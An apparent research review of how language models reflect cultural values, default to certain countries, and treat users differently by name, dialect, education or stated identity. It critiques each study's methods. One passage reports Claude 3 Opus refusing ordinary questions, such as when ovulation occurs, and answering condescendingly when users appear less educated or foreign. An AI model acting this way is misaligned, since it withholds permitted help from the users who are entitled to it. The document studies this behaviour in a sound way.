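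The researchers told the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and report their replies, rather than asking for its own opinion. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to the country. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined reply as for or against. Across topics, the researchers correlated the shares in favour with those among real respondents to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

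Among the Gemma models, better scores on language benchmarks went with closer agreement in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only for English. Danish and Portuguese showed no clear relationship, and in Dutch, better scores went with weaker agreement. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language skill may help up to a threshold, after which other things matter more. Gemma's smaller models may have been below that threshold.

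How steadily a model answered predicted agreement better than its language skill did. Part of this is arithmetic, because random variation in a model's answers weakens any correlation with them. If the survey figures are exact, then approximately

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency)

where consistency is the correlation between two runs of the same model. A model with a true correlation of 0.8 and a consistency of 0.25 would show only 0.4, which is about the highest value in the study. A steadier model would score higher even if its average opinions stayed the same. The researchers allowed for consistency in their analysis, but each family has only three models, so a real link could easily escape notice. "No consistent link" is a fair description of the result, and "no link" would go too far.

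In English, all six models were closer to American values than to those of English speakers generally. The same was true of five models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Dutch has more text online than Danish, so the amount of text can't by itself explain these differences between languages.

### Regional models

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made for India with six global ones, including GPT-4o, to see whether models built for one country fit its culture better. On the two dimensions of values that Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was.

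Four of the Indian models started from a global model that was also tested, which makes the comparison more informative. The table gives their scores on CulturalBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about customs.

| Global model → Indian model | Indian customs | American customs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
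| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta scored higher on knowledge of India than the model it came from, and the gain was just 3 points. On the Indian stories in NormAd that name only the country, Sarvam-M's accuracy fell from 61% to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the American stories rose 4 points, so the drop wasn't simply a failure to answer in the required format.

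Some of these losses may come from differences in post-training rather than from the Indian data. The developers often started from a pretrained model and did their own post-training, but the test compared the result with the global company's finished assistant. An Indian team with less money for post-training could end up with a weaker assistant regardless of the data it added.

The added data were also less Indian than one would expect given the models' purpose. Agarwal and colleagues read the technical reports and found that nearly all the teams relied on instructions translated from English or on small local collections. Airavata, Gajendra and Nanda, for example, learned partly from machine-translated instructions. The study is therefore good evidence that training a model in another language doesn't by itself teach it the culture of the people who speak that language. It doesn't show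 what effect a large body of text by Indian authors would have, and Agarwal and colleagues call for such text.

In 2024, Qwen1.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest score of any model on BLEnD's Chinese-language questions about China. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, beat GPT-4 on questions about North Korea. Myung and colleagues credit richer local data for these results, which is plausible, though they didn't test it.

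Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write about a favourite festival, food and public figure, and to email a boss for time off. Most received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to those that Indians wrote without AI (0.575 on average) than essays written with GPT-4o were (0.559). Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali as the festival, but 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. It also suggested a barbecue to a participant who chose to write about India's Independence Day.

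When the researchers told Sarvam-M that it was helping an Indian user, every first suggestion became Indian, but the descriptions still read like a tourist brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". A score based on counting Indian foods would have been perfect despite these descriptions.

### Which country a model chooses

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, April 2026) tests models with questions that don't name a country. Its test, CROQ, has 31,680 questions, 1,320 in each of 24 languages. A typical prompt asks what values shape family life "in region/place" and tells the model to be brief and choose the place itself. GPT-4o mini extracted the places from each answer and was right in 98% of the 264 cases checked.

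Across the eight models, countries where the question's language is official made up between 43% (Command R) and 78% (GPT-4o mini) of references. Among other countries, Japan was the most common in five models and the United States in two, and those countries tied for first in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Japan's lead is partly a result of how the study counts references. English questions produced 2,893 references to Japan, more than in any other language, but the study left out references to the United States in English because English is spoken there. Without the English and Japanese questions, Japan has 10,368 references and the United States 8,782, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. Models mention Japan surprisingly often, but "obsessed" is too strong a word.

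The countries that models chose also varied by subject. The United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. South Korea, which models rarely chose on other subjects, was third on media and entertainment. These choices resemble the countries' reputations abroad, and models may be picking whichever country makes the most recognisable example.

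Answers mentioned more places in languages with more text on the web. The correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and the number of places mentioned was 0.84. In English, only 31% of references were to English-speaking countries, while in Assamese, 83% were to India. A focus on India may well be the better default for Assamese speakers, since mentioning many countries isn't a sign of respect if the user wanted to know about home.

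### When the skew appears in training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared open models before and after post-training, using the English questions. For the pretrained models, they reworded each question as a sentence to complete. They measured how evenly a model spread its references with normalised entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ / log *n*

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of references to place *i*, and *n* is the number of places. The value is 1 if a model mentions every place equally often and 0 if it always mentions the same one. OLMo's developers also publish a version from the middle of post-training, which narrows down the stage.

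| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, when references to the United States and Japan rose sharply. The models also named more places. The count for OLMo 2 7B rose from 102 to 151, but most of the additional places appeared rarely.

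This timing fits the finding that popular fine-tuning sets contain much less cultural material than the web does, but nobody has measured whether the fine-tuning data favour Japan. Fine-tuning might also exaggerate an existing preference, much as preference training can take a model from modestly favouring blunt answers to almost always giving them. This explanation is credible for at least part of the skew because the United States was already prominent in the pretrained models' answers.

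The different wording used for pretrained models could also have affected the comparison, and English may not be typical of other languages. Several of the models were already old when the study came out. The main test included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and an August 2024 version of Command R, and the stage comparison used Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

### Facts that depend on where you live

The models tested in *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) include newer ones such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The test, LocQA, has 44 questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" and "When does the tax year end?" None of the questions names a country. Annotators supplied the right answer to each question for 49 places, 2,156 answers in all.

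To measure the American default, the researchers calculated how often a model's answers in the 11 languages other than English contained the American answer. They then subtracted how often the American answer would also be right locally. For example, the dataset gives the legal drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that replies "21" in Indonesian may be correct. On average, 50% of the models' answers included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from this overlap. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

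Much of that excess came from the 17.5% of responses in which a model gave the right local answer and added the American one. For example, a question in Korean about "my international phone code" produced codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. The user still got what they needed. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the American date, 17 September 1787. In another 8.7%, the question was in a language shared by several countries and the model chose an answer that matched the American one, such as 911 as the emergency number in Spanish. That is right for Mexico, but someone in Spain needs 112.

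Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased the American default in every family of open models that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared. It also made models list more answers per question, and the two increases had a correlation of 0.95. Longer lists are more likely to include the United States. Tuning therefore seems to have made the models more cautious about assuming a country, with the side effect that they usually added the United States as an extra example.

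Among countries that share a language, those with more people had an advantage. Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than they would have if the models had treated Spanish-speaking countries evenly, and Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua appeared less often. The advantage grew with the logarithm of the population, so going from 1 million speakers to 10 million added about as much as going from 10 million to 100 million. Instruction tuning generally reduced these differences, probably again because the models listed more countries.

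LocQA and CROQ use different kinds of question, which may explain why models appear to favour America in the first and Japan in the second. CROQ's questions call for an example from anywhere, while LocQA's call for a fact that the user presumably needs at home. The American excess in LocQA also varied by subject, from 23 to 30 points for questions about government, infrastructure and language to only 7 points for leisure and culture. CROQ consists largely of cultural questions, so one would expect a weaker American lead there.

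### Knowledge that models hold but do not voice

A model that gives the wrong answer by default may still be able to give the right one, and the simplest check is to name the country in the prompt. In 2024, Tao and colleagues told GPT models to answer survey questions as a person from a given place. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this instruction reduced Western bias for most countries and territories, but had no effect or made the bias worse for some. Without the instruction, the GPT models leaned towards self-expression values. A group of 21 newer models had the same lean, which left only 41% of people within their range.

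Later results are mixed. In the CAReDiO experiments, an instruction of this kind produced most of the improvement that tuning did. In *Fluent but Foreign*, such an instruction moved the global models about 20% closer to India on the map of values, but moved the Indian models only 6% closer.

Models sometimes default to American answers even when the prompt names another country, as Mor-Lan and colleagues found when they put "Locale: Mexico" before a question. Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones had a larger share of American answers among their mistakes. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more American answers, because more accurate models make fewer mistakes overall. For example, a model with 6 American answers among 30 mistakes would have a share of 20%, while one with 4 among 10 would have a share of 40%, even though it made fewer mistakes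 and gave fewer American answers.

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, looked inside 18 open models for knowledge that doesn't appear in the models' answers. They chose mythology because folklorists have catalogued the same roles, such as the supreme sky god, across many traditions. They used 27 roles in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Egyptian and Chinese.

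The first test gave a model a sentence with a name and a role but no culture, such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god". The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the culture from the numbers the model computed while processing the sentence. In the second test, the model had to pick the right name from ten, one per tradition. In the third, it was given the tradition and the role and had to produce the name.

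| Model | Probe identifies the culture | Model picks the name | Model produces the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88% | 95% | 35% |
| Average of 18 models | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures well but lose the distinction when they produce words. As evidence, they copied internal states from a prompt about one culture into a prompt about another, and found that this changed which name the model preferred mainly when they did it in the last quarter of the network.

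The gap is real, but "known and suppressed" isn't the only way to describe it. The probe's sentence already contains the name, and recognising that Ukko sounds Finnish is easier, for people as well as for models, than recalling Ukko when asked for the Finnish sky god. A classifier given only the spelling of the names was right 60% of the time, so much of the probe's 79% may need no knowledge of mythology. The models' wrong answers also look more like guesses than like a habit of replacing Finnish gods with Zeus, which would produce more consistent answers. When a model got a name wrong in all five wordings of a question, its five answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time.

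Some of the scoring is also strict. The catalogue lists Thor as the Norse sky god, so a model that answers Odin, the chief Norse god, may lose the point.

The multiple-choice results are better evidence of unused knowledge, since Gemma and Qwen picked the right name 95% of the time. Models probably produce Zeus easily because so many documents mention him, and more text about Ukko might make him easier to recall too. The researchers infer that more text from neglected cultures would do little for most of the failures because the models already represent those cultures, but this doesn't follow.

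The models' answers also depended on the language of the question. Models did 24 points better on Greek gods in English than in modern Greek, but 6 points better on Finnish gods in Finnish and 7 points better on Chinese gods in Chinese. Counting a name as found if a model gave it in either language raised the success rate by 8 points over the better single language. BLEnD reported a related pattern in 2024. Models did better in the local language when it had plenty of text, but better in English for languages with little text, such as Amharic.

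Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, translated the internal states of three older open models into lists of words and found that ideas distinctive of one culture often turned up for another. In their multiple-choice test, the wrong options for a question about a popular Chinese family game included Monopoly and the Korean board game *yutnori*. When models were wrong, they tended to choose answers from neighbouring or dominant cultures. The mixing was weaker for cultures with little text, probably because the models had learned too little about them to confuse them with others.

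Both accounts could be true of the same model, but developers would need a different fix for each. A better prompt can bring out a fact that the model has stored separately, but it is less likely to separate two customs that the model has merged.

### How far the tests can be trusted

The most serious objection to survey tests is that the answers depend on the question's format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the typical difference between countries (one standard deviation). A researcher who compared two models using different formats could therefore mistake an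 effect of the format for a cultural difference.

A test can create a preference by forcing a model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues reproduced an unequal ranking when they required the model to favour one side, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison.

They also told models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another, and 1.9 times as far with an automatically optimised prompt. Some of that distance probably arises because a country's result summarises many people and tends to fall between the options, while a model that gives one answer has to choose an option. If two countries average 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 with four evenly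 spaced options, the closest a single answer can come to either is about 0.12, more than the 0.10 between them. The drop from 6.1 to 1.9 also shows that the result depends heavily on the prompt. The evidence that models are inconsistent is strong, but these ratios exaggerate how badly models imitate a country.

A second objection is that what the tests measure is too limited to be called culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and argue that most treat culture as a list of facts or a set of average opinions. Anthropologists see it as something people do, dispute and change, depending on the occasion and who is present. The benchmarks often equate a culture with a country and treat a few annotators' answers as representative of everyone in it. In BLEnD, on average only 3.2 of the 5 people from a place agreed on the most common answer, which supports the criticism.

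The objections weaken some results more than others. Claims that a model "has" the values of a country are the least secure, including the position of each Indian model on the map of values, which is based on ten questions. Rystrøm and colleagues' finding still warns against assuming that a model skilled in a language will agree with the values of its speakers. In CROQ, the answers of all eight models favor countries where the question's language is spoken, and the effect is too large to be explained by wording. The order of Japan and the United States, however, could easily change with another prompt.

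The tests of knowledge are more reliable. Agarwal and colleagues put the CulturalBench options in all 24 possible orders and repeated each five times, so the 12-point loss from Llama 2 to Gajendra isn't an effect of option order. LocQA has no answer options, and a second AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order. The errors it measures also matter regardless of any theory of culture. For example, a person in Madrid who is told to call 911 has been given the wrong emergency number. The gap between the United States and Ethiopia in BLEnD is so wide that different wording would hardly close it. But these results concern only facts, and a model could get all of them right and still be condescending.

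Even a perfect test of a finished model could not show that varied data caused a good result. Qwen and GPT-4 differ in size, training methods and post-training as well as in their data, which their makers don't publish. The models in each of Agarwal and colleagues' pairs share a starting point, which removes some of those differences, but the Indian teams changed the language, the amount of data and the training method together. CROQ's correlation with web text has a similar weakness, because languages with a lot of text also tend to have more speakers in more countries, and models follow instructions better in them. Any of these could explain the wider range of places.

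## Tests in which only the user's apparent background changes

A model can describe a country's customs accurately and still serve users from that country badly. Researchers check for this with counterfactual tests, sending the same request more than once and changing only a cue to the user's background, such as a name, a dialect or a stated nationality.

### How the test works

Let *m*(*q*, *a*) be the score of a model's answer to request *q* when the user appears to belong to group *a*. The score might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of appearing to belong to group *a* rather than group *b* is then

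Effect = average of *m*(*q*, *a*) − *m*(*q*, *b*) over all requests

Both apparent users ask the same questions, so a gap between their scores can't come from one user asking harder questions. The users are imaginary, however, and the result may depend on how the researchers signal their backgrounds.

Some differences between the answers are welcome, such as recipes that suit the user's religion, but lower accuracy, more refusals, a patronising tone and wrong assumptions about the user are not. Most studies therefore use requests for which the user's background should make no difference, though this can be hard to judge. For example, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues point out in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) that extreme tiredness and nausea are heart attack symptoms for many women, so the right medical advice may depend on the user's sex.

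### Less educated and foreign users in 2024

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 give some users worse answers to questions that the models answer correctly for others. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, but its results describe models from early 2024.

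The researchers put a short biography before each multiple-choice question. One described a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston. Another described Alexei, who had little schooling, wrote in broken English and spent his days fishing and repairing old cars in a Russian village. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions from which the team took 1,000.

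In the most informative part of the study, the researchers changed the education of an American user and an Iranian user but kept their hobbies and other details the same. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | American, more / less educated | Iranian, more / less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% / 96.2% | 96.0% / 95.4% |
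| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% / 91.7% | 94.8% / 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% / 74.3% | 77.0% / 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 25.5 points when the Iranian user had less education, but by only 2.4 points when the American user did. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in this comparison, though it fell by 2 to 3 points with another set of biographies of less educated users. Llama 3 did much worse with every biography, including the highly educated American's, so its losses weren't specific to less educated users. The biographies may have lowered its accuracy just by adding irrelevant text.

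Foreign origin alone had less effect. Among highly educated users, Claude scored lower on TruthfulQA for Iranian users than when it was given no biography, but higher for Chinese users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no significant differences by country. Scores fell most when traits were combined, especially foreign origin and little education.

Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. The other two models refused fewer than 2% in either case. Claude declined to tell one less educated user when ovulation usually occurs, but answered the question for others. When it refused less educated users, the researchers judged its language condescending, patronising or mocking 43.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

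Claude may have gotten science questions wrong because it treated the biography as a character to play, and a character with little schooling would get them wrong, rather than because it had a low opinion of the user. It sometimes wrote in broken English or answered as though it lived in the user's village. Real users would get worse answers either way, but a developer would need a different fix for each problem.

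Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. They suggest that biased training data and raters with little knowledge of a subject may have caused the results, but they didn't test either explanation.

### Weaker English in newer models

Alexei's biography combined poor English with several other traits. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied only the quality of the English. They took Chinese prompts for writing tasks from real chats with AI systems and had a model translate each one into English of varying quality. The versions differed in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). In September 2026 the team reported how 34 open models had answered a sample of 5,000 of these prompts.

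The study distinguishes whether an answer does what the user wanted from whether its prose copies the weaknesses of the user's own. To judge the first, another AI model gave each answer an overall score out of 5, using a good translation of the original prompt as a guide to what the user meant. Zhou and colleagues call this score "correctness", but it measures quality rather than the share of facts that a model gets right.

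The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes, but their answers tended to be less organised when the prompt was poorly organised, and to use plainer words when the prompt's vocabulary was limited. Answers to worse-written prompts were also of lower overall quality. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt, on a four-point scale, went with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, so going from the worst level to the best would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher.

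Some of this effect has little to do with English. Prompts at the study's lowest level for content are meant to have vague or off-topic ideas, and a vague request gives any assistant less to work with. When the researchers compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, better vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers, but better grammar was associated with slightly worse ones. The AI judge's scores also had a correlation of only 0.55 with people's scores. The study is fairly good evidence that poorly written requests get somewhat worse answers, but it doesn't establish that grammatical mistakes lead to worse answers.

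Users sometimes want a model to mirror their style. Someone writing to a neighbour, for example, may want a message in the simple English they normally use. But a job applicant who asks for help because their English is weak wants better English than their own, and a model that mirrors the style of their request won't provide it.

### Career advice without refusals

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (February 2026), Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues sent 30 everyday requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each request began by describing the user as a younger or older man or woman who was either US-born or an immigrant, which made eight identities. Neither model refused any of the requests.

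The researchers then measured tone by counting certain words. GPT-4 used hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often with younger men than with older US-born women, but the difference was less than one word per answer. Llama's answers to older immigrant women were less positive than those to younger immigrant men, while GPT-4's answers showed no significant differences in positivity.

These differences could easily be chance. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of identities for each model and measure, a total of 112 comparisons for hedging and positive tone alone. Even if identity had no effect, about 5 or 6 of these would, on average, pass the usual test of significance (*p* < 0.05). Three of the eight strongest differences that the paper lists pass it. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

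The absence of refusals is a clearer but narrow result. Career advice is harmless, the GPT-4 version tested dates from early 2024, and the required format left little room for differences in content. Claude 3 Opus refused mostly when questions involved subjects such as weapons, drugs or reproduction, which this test avoided.

### Stated identity and dialect

A model may treat a person's dialect quite differently from a direct statement of their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed this with older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024). They adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which listeners hear two dialects and judge the speakers. In prompts that never mentioned race, the models read texts in African American English or standard American English and predicted what the writers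 were like.

The models linked the dialect to less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Yet their answers were much more favourable when the researchers asked directly about African Americans. Training on human feedback widened this gap because it improved the answers to direct questions but left the associations with dialect in place.

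Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't adequately explain the results. But their method only measures how a model judges a writer, so it doesn't show how well the model would help that person.

Haq and Saldías (2026) examined the content of models' responses in *Dialect vs Demographics*, a study for FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. They collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, which had to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some requests, the user said they were Black, White or Singaporean. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

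Gemma more often failed to complete the sentence for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White. It failed much less often when the instruction was in dialect. Qwen never refused, so the result on refusals comes from only one model. Differences in tone were small. Answers to requests in dialect were somewhat less softened, especially on politics and religion.

Haq and Saldías believe that safety training makes models react to words that name an identity but overlook dialect. Their own check of the refusals casts doubt on this, because only about 2% were explicit. In the rest, Gemma responded in other ways, such as asking for the full prompt, which looks more like confusion about the task than caution. The requests that stated an identity were also worded differently from those that didn't, which may have invited a more conversational reply. This difference in wording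 can't explain the gap between Black and White users, because their requests were otherwise identical.

The dialect was also synthetic. The researchers drafted it with a language model's help and checked it against linguistic descriptions, but native speakers did not write it. Only the instruction was in dialect, and it used a few conspicuous features to represent a whole way of speaking. The study therefore shows how two models react to those features, which may differ from how they treat people who speak the dialect. African American English is scarce in pretraining data, and reward models judge answers in it less accurately. Both are good reasons to repeat the test with real users' writing.

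### Names and presumed cultures

Few users tell an assistant their race, but many give their name. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) cite an OpenAI finding that a user's name is the most common item in ChatGPT's memory. They tested whether a first name alone makes a model presume the user's culture.

The team used 900 popular names from 30 countries. Each prompt gave the user's name, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals or traditions. Another AI model judged whether the answer favoured a particular culture, and agreed with human labels 95% of the time. Models favour some cultures even without a name, most often Japan's and India's, so the researchers subtracted this default:

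Effect of a name = share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share without it

For Korean and Russian names, the effect in Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.4 to 0.5, meaning that a Korean name, for example, made suggestions tailored to Korea far more common. For Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names, the effect was sometimes below zero. Questions containing the word "tradition" produced especially large effects. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4o mini, which the team tested with fewer names.

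When several countries share a name, the models tended to associate it with only one or two of those countries. For James, the score was 12.2% for the United States and 0.6% for Canada, a ratio of about 21 to 1. The United States has only about eight times as many people, so population alone doesn't explain the gap. Pretraining could produce this pattern if the data contains far more American than Canadian text about people called James.

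Whether these assumptions do harm depends on the user. Someone called Ji-woo who lives in Seoul may be pleased to get Korean breakfast ideas, while a Ji-woo who grew up in Leeds may find them presumptuous, and a model can't tell the two apart by name alone. Pawar and colleagues argue that a model should make its assumptions clear so that the user can correct them. Their study measured how often models presume a culture, but not whether people with these names wanted them to.

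### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

An assistant with a memory can rely on what users have told it, which should be safer than guessing from a name, but it also has to recognise when that information is irrelevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced RPEval, a benchmark for this. In one of its examples, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that recommends fast tracks because of that preference has misunderstood the request.

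The model is given a request and a preference, and must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or base the whole answer on it. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the material, and people checked the 953 examples in the final test. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly when the preference was irrelevant and when the whole answer should be based on it.

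| | Should ignore the preference | Should follow the preference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% | 24% |

The models did this badly even though they were instructed to consider whether each preference applied. With several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and models did so 2% to 6% of the time. Requiring every judgment to be correct exaggerates that gap. Someone who is right 93% of the time on each of five preferences gets all five right about 70% of the time, while someone who is right half the time gets all five right about 3% of the time.

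Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results don't show a clear trend, since the smallest of the four models, Qwen2.5, did worst. All four models are now old.

Other benchmarks from 2026 support the main finding. In *OP-Bench* (2026), memory systems retrieved stored information even when it was irrelevant to the request, and the models then gave it too much weight. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), memory raised the failure rate on tests of sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) from 19.3% to between 37.5% and 44.9%. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether an assistant keeps repeating the same preference or brings up private information in the wrong setting.

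These are errors of judgment rather than gaps in knowledge, so more varied training data may not help. Feng and colleagues reduced them with a procedure that makes the model work out what the user probably meant before it uses a preference. The procedure resolved nearly 80% of the bad cases they collected from a commercial assistant.

### Different cues, different conclusions

Most of these studies use one kind of cue and treat the result as a finding about a group. Two papers from January 2026 tested whether that is justified, and both found that the choice of cue can change the conclusion.

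For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and, in a later revision, GPT-5.2. The imaginary users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The prompts included all the information needed for a fair answer, so the user's race and gender should have made no difference. The researchers signalled race through a first name, African American English, an earlier chat by a real person, or a note in the assistant's memory stating the user's race. They signalled gender in the same ways, except for dialect.

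Three models and three kinds of advice gave nine combinations. In eight of them, the model favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the difference was too large to be chance. The same was true of men and women, also in eight combinations. In a study with only one cue, the direction of the difference would not have matched the majority of cues 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

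The majority result is not necessarily right, however. Three of the seven sources of racial cues were lists of names, so names had a large influence on it. This helps explain why the results for names rarely differed from the majority, while those for dialect differed in six of the nine combinations. Many of the differences were also small, and a study with so many prompts can reliably detect effects that few users would notice.

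The researchers also measured how each cue changed the answers to individual prompts, compared with having no cue. The changes from different lists of names had a correlation of 0.99, but part of that agreement is automatic. Every change is measured from the same uncued answers, so any random variation in those answers affects all the comparisons. Suppose names had no effect, each list's result was an average over 100 names, and a single answer had a random variance of σ². The changes from two lists would still have a correlation of

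σ² / (σ² + σ²/100) ≈ 0.99

The high correlation between lists is therefore weak evidence that names have a consistent effect. The low correlation between dialect and the other cues is more informative. It averages about 0.49, while by the same reasoning chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.7 between names and dialect.

One reason the cues give different results is that models often don't connect them with a race. The researchers asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often two of the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to indicate a Black user.

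| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% |
| Earlier chat | under 2% | under 2% |

Cues to a user's background also carry other information. An earlier chat adds a topic and makes the prompt longer, while a dialect changes the words of the request. The reading level of the prompt helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did, apparently in response to the language itself.

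Weeber and colleagues tested more models and more groups. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o mini, 1,666 requests for advice, judgments and writing. They varied the user's apparent age, gender or race through a name, a direct statement or an earlier chat. Names and statements appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the background instructions given to a model before the conversation. For each cue, the researchers made 24 comparisons, one for each combination of eight tasks and three traits.

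Names in the system prompt produced a significant difference between groups in only 1 of the 24 comparisons, but direct statements in the user's message produced one in 20. Whether a researcher finds bias therefore depends heavily on which cue the test uses. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a direct statement as a request to tailor the answer. Someone who writes "I am 60" before asking about salary may well expect the answer to take their age into account.

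Earlier chats with real people, which the researchers consider the most realistic cue, produced differences in 9 of the 24 comparisons. Only 2 of those 9 showed the same differences between the same groups with any other cue. In some tasks, different cues produced opposite differences. When models judged who was at fault in personal disputes, they were often more accurate for Black users than for White users if the cue was an earlier chat, and less accurate if the user stated their race.

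These results are also limited, because the researchers used only five chats for each group and didn't control the topics. If one group's chats happened to be about religion and another's about travel, the topic could have caused the difference. This is another reason not to rely on one cue, but it also means that chats aren't a reliable standard for judging the other cues.

Weeber and colleagues found that the models' answers were similar overall whichever cue they received, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. These correlations are between the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, while Tonneau and colleagues compared the changes each cue caused. A model can give nearly the same answers under every cue and still produce small differences between groups that change direction from one cue to the next.

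### Reading a result from one cue

A finding based on one cue may still be correct, but it is evidence only about that cue. If a model gives worse advice when a request is in African American English, people who write that way get worse advice, whether or not the model has guessed their race. The result doesn't show that the model gives worse advice to Black users in general, many of whom don't write to assistants in the dialect.

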